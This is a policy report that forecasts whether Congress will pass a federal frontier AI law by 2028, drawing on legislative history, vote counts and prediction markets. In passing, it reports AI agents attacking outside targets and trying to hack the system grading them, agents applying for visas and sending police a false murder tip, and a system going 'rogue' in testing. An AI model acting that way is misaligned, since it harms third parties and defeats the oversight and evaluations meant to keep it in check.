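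American drug law is the classic example. In autumn 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in the poison diethylene glycol. The mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Massengill hadn't tested it for safety, and no law required the company to. The Food and Drug Administration could seize the bottles only because the word "elixir" on the label implied alcohol, which the product didn't contain.

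A stronger drug bill had been stuck in Congress since 1933. Makers of patent medicines opposed it, and committees and agencies quarrelled over who should regulate drug advertising. Eight months after the deaths, President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Congress added that requirement because of the disaster. It settled the quarrel over advertising separately by giving that authority to the Federal Trade Commission.

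The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on company accounts and auditors, passed only after two scandals. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, and the House passed a fairly mild bill in April. A stricter Senate bill cleared its committee on June 18 but faced strong opposition from Republicans and accountants. A week later, the telephone company WorldCom admitted to $3.8 billion in false accounting. The Senate passed the strict bill 97 to 0 in July, and President George W. Bush signed the final version five weeks after WorldCom's announcement. It became law even though Democrats held the Senate and Republicans held the House and the presidency.

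An oil spill led Congress to settle a dispute over preemption. The House and Senate had argued for more than a decade over whether a federal oil spill liability law should override state laws. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which let states impose greater liability.

Other shocks led to much less. In 2017 hackers stole the data of about 147 million Americans from the credit bureau Equifax. The following year Congress made credit freezes free but set no general security standards for companies that hold personal data. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook users' data, but Congress passed no privacy law in response. The murder of 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 had every feature Birkland lists,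 yet a bipartisan Senate proposal on background checks for gun buyers got only 54 of the 60 votes it needed.

These cases are too few and too famous to establish a rule, but they suggest that Congress acted when people could see who had been hurt and fewer than 41 senators were committed to opposing the bill. Data theft never met the first condition, and gun legislation did not meet the second.

The AI incidents of 2026 meet the first condition poorly. In the most serious one, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets over the summer, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system that graded them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but feared that a more capable swarm could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to 12 months. In October, Anthropic disclosed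 that its agents had tried to apply for visas on a State Department website and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

These cases are closer to Cambridge Analytica than to the elixir. Most became public because a company chose to disclose them, sometimes well after the event, which gave it some control over how the public heard. They also happen often, so each one is less of a shock.

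The sponsors also have the advantage that their bills are already written. If an AI system did visible harm in 2027, they could start from the SAFE AI Act or one of the FRONTIER Act's three versions, just as the Senate started from an existing bill after WorldCom. Such a focusing event would probably get them a vote, though it is the kind of event they want their bills to prevent. They would still have to agree on one text, and they might choose one that addresses the latest incident rather than the greatest danger.

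### Developers who ask for limits

The platforms that fought AICOA never asked Congress to restrain them. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down. The essay proposed three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
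2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay but made no similar commitment, according to Lau and colleagues. OpenAI paused training later that month and also held back its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

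The second step has a legal problem because antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. Amodei wanted the government to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety discussions. Six days after the essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that an illegal agreement to slow down had reduced the value of paid subscriptions. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

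This gives some developers a new reason to want a law. A developer that slows down alone risks losing customers to rivals, but arranging a joint slowdown with them risks an antitrust lawsuit. A federal limit would bind every developer, and companies may legally lobby for it together. Even a federal floor could therefore be worth having, although it would never save a developer money on compliance.

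It is less clear how much developers want such a law. Altman welcomed a "federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements" but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation. In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill that disappointed many safety advocates. It would have let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model only when the danger was imminent, and overridden some state laws, including California's SB 53. Critics called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic promised to revise it.

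By late November the company's stated position was much stronger. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a federal law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The essay also called for the law to be mainly a floor and to leave existing liability for harm intact, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which supports both points.

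Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. That is a good reason for Congress to write the limits itself rather than reject them. The larger doubt is whether other developers would follow Anthropic, since Meta and OpenAI's president have both funded super PACs on the other side. But unlike in the AICOA fight, the companies facing regulation are not united against it, which makes it easier for a wavering senator to vote yes.

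### Do voluntary promises lead to law?

On September 29 Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. They promised internal controls, outside auditors to check them and a board committee to review the findings (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies also said they would work to stop their systems from hacking others. The accord has no penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding".

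The accord could be a first draft of a law. The signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to put the steps into law, and Amodei called it "a start". A developer that already pays auditors would lose little if Congress required them, and would gain if its rivals had to pay too. Similarly, state frontier AI laws mostly require plans that large developers were already publishing. The Federal Trade Commission may also be able to act on the promises, because it can sue companies that deceive the public about their own practices.

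The opposite view is that promises relieve the pressure for a law. In 1993 senators threatened to regulate violent video games. The industry set up its own rating board the following year, and Congress dropped the matter. In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the Biden White House that they would test their models before release, and said the commitments should last until regulations on the same subjects took effect. More than three years later, Congress has not passed any such regulations.

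Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the accord as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the meeting, promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

The accord probably didn't cause the House's inaction in 2026, because Johnson had said two weeks earlier that companies could police themselves. It is likely to matter more in 2027, when Democrats control the schedule but need Republican senators' votes and Trump's signature, because it lets those senators and Trump argue that the problem is already being handled. On balance, the accord hinders a law as long as its signatories seem to be keeping their word, but a public breach would strengthen the case for one.

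Trump has also set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027. If Clayton recommended putting the accord's steps into law, Republicans would find it much easier to support a bill.

### China as an argument for and against

Rivalry with China has helped some tech measures pass Congress, such as the TikTok law and the limits on American investment in Chinese AI companies. It also helped stop AICOA, which some senators feared would weaken American companies. The outcomes differed mostly because the laws that passed mainly restricted Chinese companies or American investment in them, while AICOA would have restricted American companies, as frontier safety bills would.

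The argument affected Trump's own order on AI safety. An early version would have given the government up to 90 days to review advanced models before release. Trump cancelled the signing ceremony in May because the text might threaten America's lead over China, according to Newsday. The order he signed in June cut the period to 30 days and relies on companies to take part voluntarily. But Trump issued an order in the first place because more powerful models had alarmed some federal officials, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

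Security arguments can therefore support testing, particularly for weapons and cyberattacks, while weighing against anything that delays a release. How much a delay matters depends on the size of the American lead. A three-month review matters little strategically if the lead is a year, but it uses up most of a four-month lead. Amodei thinks the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and wants Congress to protect it with stricter chip controls. Combining chip controls with safety duties might appeal to national security conservatives, but it would unite Nvidia with the developers who oppose the duties, and the White House has already opposed one of the chip bills.

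### Allies with different demands

The coalition for regulating AI is wider than the one behind any of the stalled bills. Safety researchers fear catastrophe, unions fear for jobs, and child safety groups want rules for chatbots and social media. Populists on the left and right distrust the companies' power, and national security conservatives worry about weapons and about China stealing models. As with the earlier bills, passage depends largely on whether these groups can accept the same text.

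They disagree most sharply about speed. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on AI data centres. *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers*, a sympathetic opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, presents the moratorium as a way to pause AI until it is safe. National security conservatives mostly want to build faster than China. Organised labour is divided too. The Alliance for American Manufacturing (2026), which brings together steelmakers and the United Steelworkers union, found that 69 percent of voters worried about AI's effect on manufacturing jobs. But it also wants data centres built with American materials, and a moratorium would cancel those orders.

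State law causes another conflict. The White House offered to back KOSA in return for overriding state AI laws. That deal would have given child safety groups something they had sought for years, but it would have hurt safety researchers and unions, which have been winning state rules. California's new No Robo Bosses Act, for example, stops employers from leaving firing decisions to AI alone.

The groups could still agree on part of a law. No major group in the coalition objects to testing models for their ability to help make biological weapons, or to reporting serious incidents. This is an advantage over AICOA, whose supporters disagreed about the purpose of one of its main bans. But a bill confined to testing and reporting gives unions and parents' groups little reason to lobby for it. Adding job protections or limits on data centres would win their help but lose some conservatives. The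 sponsors will probably have to pass a narrow bill without much help from the groups that voters know best.

### Which differences help a bill pass

| Difference from the earlier bills | Effect on passage | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Voters care about AI | Helps a little | Leaders have a reason to schedule votes, but bills on power costs, jobs or children could satisfy most voters |
| Repeated AI incidents | Unclear | The bills are ready, but few people can point to a victim |
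| Some developers want binding limits | Helps | Company opposition is no longer united, and a law could allow a joint slowdown |
| The September accord | Hinders, for now | Trump and Senate Republicans can say the companies are already acting |
| Competition with China | Hinders | It favours chip controls and weapons testing but counts against delaying American models |
| A wider coalition | Unclear | The groups agree on testing and reporting, but many care more about other things |

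## How likely is a federal frontier AI law by the end of 2028?

Congress could pass an "AI safety act" that places no requirements on AI companies, so a forecast needs a definition of what counts as a frontier AI law. The Congress that convenes on January 3, 2027 could end 2028 with any of four results.

| Outcome | Text that would count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No binding law | Nothing, or only voluntary tests, studies, research money, or rules on other subjects such as chips, data centres or children's chatbots | A law that put the September accord's promises into a resolution |
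| Narrow law | An enforceable duty on frontier developers to publish safety plans, report incidents, accept tests or audits, or install a safety feature | AI Risk Evaluation Act, AI Emergency Button Act |
| Law with stopping power | Similar duties, plus power for officials, directly or through a court, to make a developer fix, suspend or withhold a model | FRONTIER Act, SAFE AI Act, MONITOR Act |
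| Weak preemption | An override of state frontier laws that asks less of developers than those laws did | The 2025 moratorium |

Executive orders don't count. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which runs public forecasting questions, used a similar standard for 2025. It did not count the TAKE IT DOWN Act as regulation of AI systems or their development, because that act deals with publishing images.

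Some AI bills with forceful names would impose no binding rules even if passed. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Republican Mike Lawler and Democrat Josh Gottheimer, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for tracking AI agents (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*), but the institute's standards are normally voluntary. Much the same is true of the parts of the Great American AI Act, Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, that would have codified existing federal programmes (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

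That draft is the hardest to classify as a whole. It would have overridden more state law than its own duties replaced, but its provisions for licensed verifiers went further than the audits Illinois requires, so it counts here as a narrow law. Anthropic's October draft barely counts as a law with stopping power, because only a court could have blocked a model.

### Counting votes in the new Congress

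Democrats have won 260 House seats and Republicans 173. The latest Democratic gain came on December 3, when a recount in southern Minnesota left Jake Johnson 317 votes ahead (Commander, 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). Louisiana will fill the last two seats in runoffs on December 12 (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*). In the Senate, Democrats will have 56 seats and Republicans 44.

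| Hurdle | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| House passage | 218 | 260 | None |
| House veto override | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Senate cloture | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Senate veto override | 67 | 56 | 11 |

These figures assume that all members vote and all Democrats vote yes. Jeffries could lose 42 Democrats and still pass a bill through the House without Republican votes. In every other case, each Democrat who defects adds one to the number of Republicans needed. If Democrats win both Louisiana runoffs, a House override would take 28 Republicans instead of 30.

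Senate Democrats could abolish the 60-vote rule with 51 votes. *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* (Mesa, 2026) reports that Schumer has refused to commit either way since the election. Abolishing the rule would do little for AI legislation before 2029, because Trump is unlikely to sign an AI bill that can't attract four Republicans, and a bill passed with 51 votes would be 16 short of overriding a veto.

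Vetoes are harder to override than the votes on a bill suggest. In December 2025 Trump vetoed money for a Colorado water pipeline that both chambers had approved unanimously, according to E&E News' *‘Bad governor’*. When the House voted on an override in January, only 35 Republicans joined all 213 Democrats, according to Fox News' *Trump calls for massive defense budget, addresses Greenland acquisition and Venezuela* (2026). Republican leaders rallied enough members behind the president to sustain the veto, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Vetoes Survive Challenge Despite Republican Concerns* (2026).

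Those 35 were about one in six House Republicans. The same share of the new, smaller Republican group would be 28, leaving an override two votes short. The share may also be lower now, because the Republicans who lost in November probably included many from competitive districts, who had the most reason to break with Trump. In the Senate, an override would need a quarter of the Republicans.

Congress has overridden Trump once, on January 1, 2021, when it enacted the annual defence bill despite his veto. He had objected partly because the bill did not repeal Section 230. The House voted 322 to 87 to override and the Senate 81 to 13. A frontier AI provision would therefore be most likely to survive a veto as part of a defence bill, although Trump could threaten a veto earlier, while negotiators were still deciding what to include.

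### Would Trump sign?

Before the midterms, Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost. Giella suggests that he might have to reconsider on AI, one of the few subjects with support in both parties. Trump's own remarks leave it unclear whether he would veto an AI bill. When a Fox Business interviewer asked in April whether AI needs safeguards or a kill switch, he answered "there should be", according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI's President and CEO on Trump's support for an AI 'kill switch'* (2026). The institute campaigns for such limits and gave this brief answer a lot of weight.

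By September the president was saying that people would "always have something to stop them", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). If he believes that, he has little reason to sign a law requiring a kill switch. Days later Roll Call reported that he still opposed regulation. Industry requests for regulation didn't change his mind that month either, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

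Trump has preferred nonbinding arrangements. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Trump also signed a voluntary accord with company leaders later that month.

But in June his administration used export controls to force an Anthropic model off the market, so he doesn't seem to object to the government stopping a model. He may object more to a law that tells him how to do it, as the July FRONTIER Act would have. The kill switch bill from Lieu and Moran might suit him better, because it would give the power to the secretaries of homeland security and commerce and the director of national intelligence, all of whom he appoints.

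The most reliable way for Congress to get President Trump's signature is probably to have enough votes to override a veto. In 2017 he signed sanctions on Russia that he called "seriously flawed", after they had passed the House 419 to 3 and the Senate 98 to 2. In November 2025 he signed a law requiring the Justice Department to release its files on Jeffrey Epstein. He had spent months calling the demand for them a hoax, and changed his position only when House Republicans were about to vote for the bill in large numbers.

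He might also sign a bill in exchange for a concession, as the White House's offer on KOSA suggests. But the concession he wants most, preemption, would lose the bill the most Democratic votes.

### From committee to signature

A law needs four things to happen in turn: the committee chairs agree on a text, both chambers give it time, it gets 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump signs it or Congress overrides his veto. The percentages are the author's judgement, informed by the history of earlier tech bills. Each is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, and together they apply to a narrow law with stopping power and weak preemption.

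| Step | Range | Middle | Chance of a law if only this step varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chairs agree on a text | 50–80% | 65% | 12–19% |
| Both chambers give it time | 70–90% | 80% | 14–18% |
| It gets 60 Senate votes | 40–70% | 55% | 11–20% |
| Trump signs it, or Congress overrides him | 35–75% | 55% | 10–21% |
| All four | 5–38% | 16% | |

**Agreeing on a text.** Schumer says he is already working with the incoming chairs, and the sponsors of the current bills all want outside testing and some power to stop a model. But at least two House committees have a claim to jurisdiction, and Democrats disagree about how far to compromise with Republicans. Preemption could divide them again. More than 250 state lawmakers have opposed federal efforts to override their AI laws (Knapp 2026, *Congress needs an AI framework now*).

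**Time.** In September some House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026). Their party will set the calendar from January, so not holding a vote would be awkward for them. The range stops at 90 percent because Schumer has other priorities and investigations will also take up time. After winning re-election as leader, Schumer said that voters wanted "an agenda of economic populism" (Rosenberg, *Schumer Wins Senate Leadership Battle, Promises 'Economic Populism'*, 2026). Jeffries has promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department, according to Hendrix and Jackson.

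Democrats need four Republican votes to reach sixty in the Senate, and four Republican senators, Hawley, Kennedy, Thune and Cruz, promoted or helped to draft frontier AI bills in 2026. But Kennedy's bill leaves companies in control of the switch, while Hawley once proposed licensing. Cruz has long opposed a large government role in AI, and Thune will be leading the opposition to Schumer. Democrats can't count on all four to support any one text, so they will probably have to find other Republicans.

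**The signature.** A bill that reached Trump would have at least a few Republican votes. He vetoed only two bills in the first 15 months of his second term, according to Ballotpedia's *Donald Trump*, but the Republican Congress rarely sent him anything he disliked. This range is the widest of the four because the outcome depends so much on one person who often changes position.

The middle values multiply to 16 percent. Even if Trump promised to sign whatever Congress sent him, the figure would rise only to 29 percent, because the other three steps would still have to succeed.

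### Why 16 percent is too low

Multiplying the average chances of each step understates the chance of a law when the same events would make several steps easier. Suppose the politics of AI are equally likely to turn favourable or hostile. The 60 votes and the signature each have an 80 percent chance in the favourable case and a 30 percent chance in the hostile one. Each averages 55 percent, and multiplying those averages gives a 30 percent chance of getting both. The true chance of getting both is 64 percent in the favourable case and 9 percent in the hostile one, which averages 36.5 percent. This correction raises the chance of a law from 16 to 19 percent.

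The calculation also follows only one bill. By September members had introduced dozens of AI bills, and Bullis (2026) picked out five of them in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Sponsors could try a separate bill, or attach their proposal to the defence bill at the end of 2027 or 2028 or to a year-end spending package.

One attempt has a 52 percent chance of getting an agreed text and time in each chamber (65 percent of 80 percent). The chance that at least one attempt gets that far is 77 percent with two independent attempts and 89 percent with three. Multiplying by the 36.5 percent chance of getting the votes and a signature gives a 28 percent chance of a law with two attempts and 32 percent with three.

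The same chairs would write the text each time, so the attempts would not really be independent, which lowers the estimate. But members would learn from a failed attempt, as the GENIUS Act's sponsors did from their lost cloture vote, which raises it. This report's estimate is 30 percent, and a reasonable person could defend anything from 15 to 45. As a rough check, majority parties in recent decades got nothing on about half of their priorities, and most did not face a president who had promised to be "Mr. Veto".

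| Outcome by the end of 2028 | Author's estimate |
|---|---|
| No binding law | 70% |
| Narrow law | 15% |
| Law with stopping power | 10% |
| Weak preemption | 5% |

A narrow law is most likely because the largest developers have already promised audits, and because a requirement to test whether models can help with weapons would fit easily into a defence bill. A law that lets the government block a model's release is almost as likely, since even the Senate draft that Thune and Cruz worked on would have allowed this.

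Weak preemption is the least likely outcome because Democrats will control the schedules in both chambers. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, worked to keep a ban on state AI laws out of the defence bill in 2025, according to Semafor's *Democrats fighting to preserve states’ ability to regulate AI* (2025). Weak preemption would probably pass only in a trade, for example for the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA).

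If a law passes, it will most likely be in December 2027 or in the weeks after the November 2028 election. A law passed after the election might do little before mid-2030 if it kept the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay.

### What forecasters and analysts expect

The published forecast closest to this question comes from Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions. It covers whether a federal law, regulation or executive order will mandate safety checks for AI models before January 20, 2029. Users put the chance at 35 percent in August 2025 (Metaculus, *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29*, 2025) and at 25 percent by that November (Metaculus, *If Trump is elected president in 2024*, 2025). Their estimate for a law alone would have been lower, because regulations and executive orders also count. Both figures predate the incidents of 2026 and the Democrats'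 victory, which should have raised the chance of a law.

Forecasts for 2026 alone were lower but not negligible:

- On May 30, 2026 the betting site Polymarket gave a federal AI safety law a 13 percent chance by the end of the year, according to Miller (2026), in *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027*.
- On June 3 a similar contract on Kalshi, a regulated exchange, stood at 17 percent, according to ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?*.
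- Two forecasts also counted executive orders. Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, from a site where people bet with play money, stood at 26 percent in May, and Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* at 21 percent in late July, with 820 forecasters.

If the markets' 13 or 17 percent chance of a law within seven months is extended to 24 months at the same monthly rate, it becomes 38 or 47 percent. But the market prices were almost certainly too high. With less than a month of 2026 left, no committee has voted on a frontier bill in this Congress. Traders had put only about $7,100 into the Kalshi contract and $99,000 into Polymarket's, and few people will tie up money for months to correct a small error. The 38 and 47 percent figures are better read as upper limits for a Congress like the last one.

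One forecast was far higher than the others. In December 2025, Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US* gave a 69 percent chance of binding safety requirements before 2029, counting some executive orders. It deserves little weight because the same traders gave only 66 percent for "before 2030", which can't be less likely than "before 2029". They also gave a 34 percent chance that a law would be in force by the end of that month.

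Manifold's market *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* stood at 24 percent in March 2026. A law that overrode only some state rules would have counted, and a Republican Congress was the most favourable setting such a law is likely to get before 2029.

Analysts disagree mostly about the veto. Knapp, who works for the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, wrote in August that Washington was getting closer to a federal framework every day and that the main danger was a fight over preemption. Brendan Steinhauser, the group's chief executive, told Giella after the election that he was optimistic about a bipartisan effort, citing the group's own poll, in which 81 percent of voters wanted candidates who support AI safety. Both are paid to push for the law they expect. Knapp is right that preemption divides the law's supporters, but leaving it out would also give Trump less reason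 to sign.

Analysts at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) were more cautious in June about the Great American AI Act. They noted that its sponsors were relatively junior and seemed to lack the backing of their parties' leaders. The change of majority only partly removes that obstacle, because Trahan's party will run the House but she will still need votes from Obernolte's party in the Senate.

Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues that any bill must survive a veto from an administration that wants a light touch, and that this creates an opening for light regulation. The veto threat is real, but it produces a light law only if Democrats prefer one to no law. Many of them may prefer to wait, because state laws stay in force in the meantime, a veto would make a good campaign issue in 2028, and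 a new president takes office in January 2029. The veto threat therefore seems more likely to result in no law than in a light one, which is the main reason the estimate for a narrow law is no higher than 15 percent.

### An accident, a court ruling or a change of mind

The 30 percent estimate is a weighted average of two scenarios. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that by mid-2028 an AI system seriously harms people whom voters can see and name, the kind of focusing event that led to the drug safety law of 1938. The estimated chance of a law is about 60 percent with such an event and about 20 percent without one, which gives 30 percent overall.

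The figure after an accident is no higher than 60 because members would still have to agree on a text, and because a smaller shock has already failed to move the government to act. When OpenAI disclosed in July that one of its systems had gone rogue in testing, an official said that Trump's technology adviser was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). An accident would also make a law more likely to include the power to stop AI systems, since one that only required reports would look weak after people had died.

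A court ruling on state laws would have a smaller effect. The Justice Department's task force could sue over California's frontier law, and if it won, developers would have less to gain from a federal bill. Having lost the state law, safety advocates might accept a federal ceiling they now reject. These effects would roughly cancel out, so the estimate would drop only to about 25 percent.

A ruling that upheld California's law would give developers more reason to support a federal one, especially as state rules are likely to multiply. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, according to Lau and colleagues. California is also due to have independent organisations assessing new frontier models by 2028, IAPP reported, so developers may soon want a single federal system of verifiers. A ruling for California would raise the estimate to perhaps 35 percent. The State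 of AI Report, an annual review of the field, noted in July that a federal law with an express preemption clause would make the litigation moot, so either side could use a pending case to press for a deal before the judges decide.

A reversal by Trump would change the estimate most. If he publicly asked Congress for a binding law, Republican senators could vote for it without fear of him, and the chance of a law would rise to about 70 percent. He has reversed himself on technology before. In 2021 he said Bitcoin seemed like a scam, and four years later he signed the GENIUS Act. He tried to ban TikTok in 2020 and then refused to enforce the 2024 law against it. If he instead promised to veto any AI bill and kept repeating it, the chance would fall to about 10 percent, mostly because AI rules could still pass as part of a defence bill that he would be reluctant to veto.
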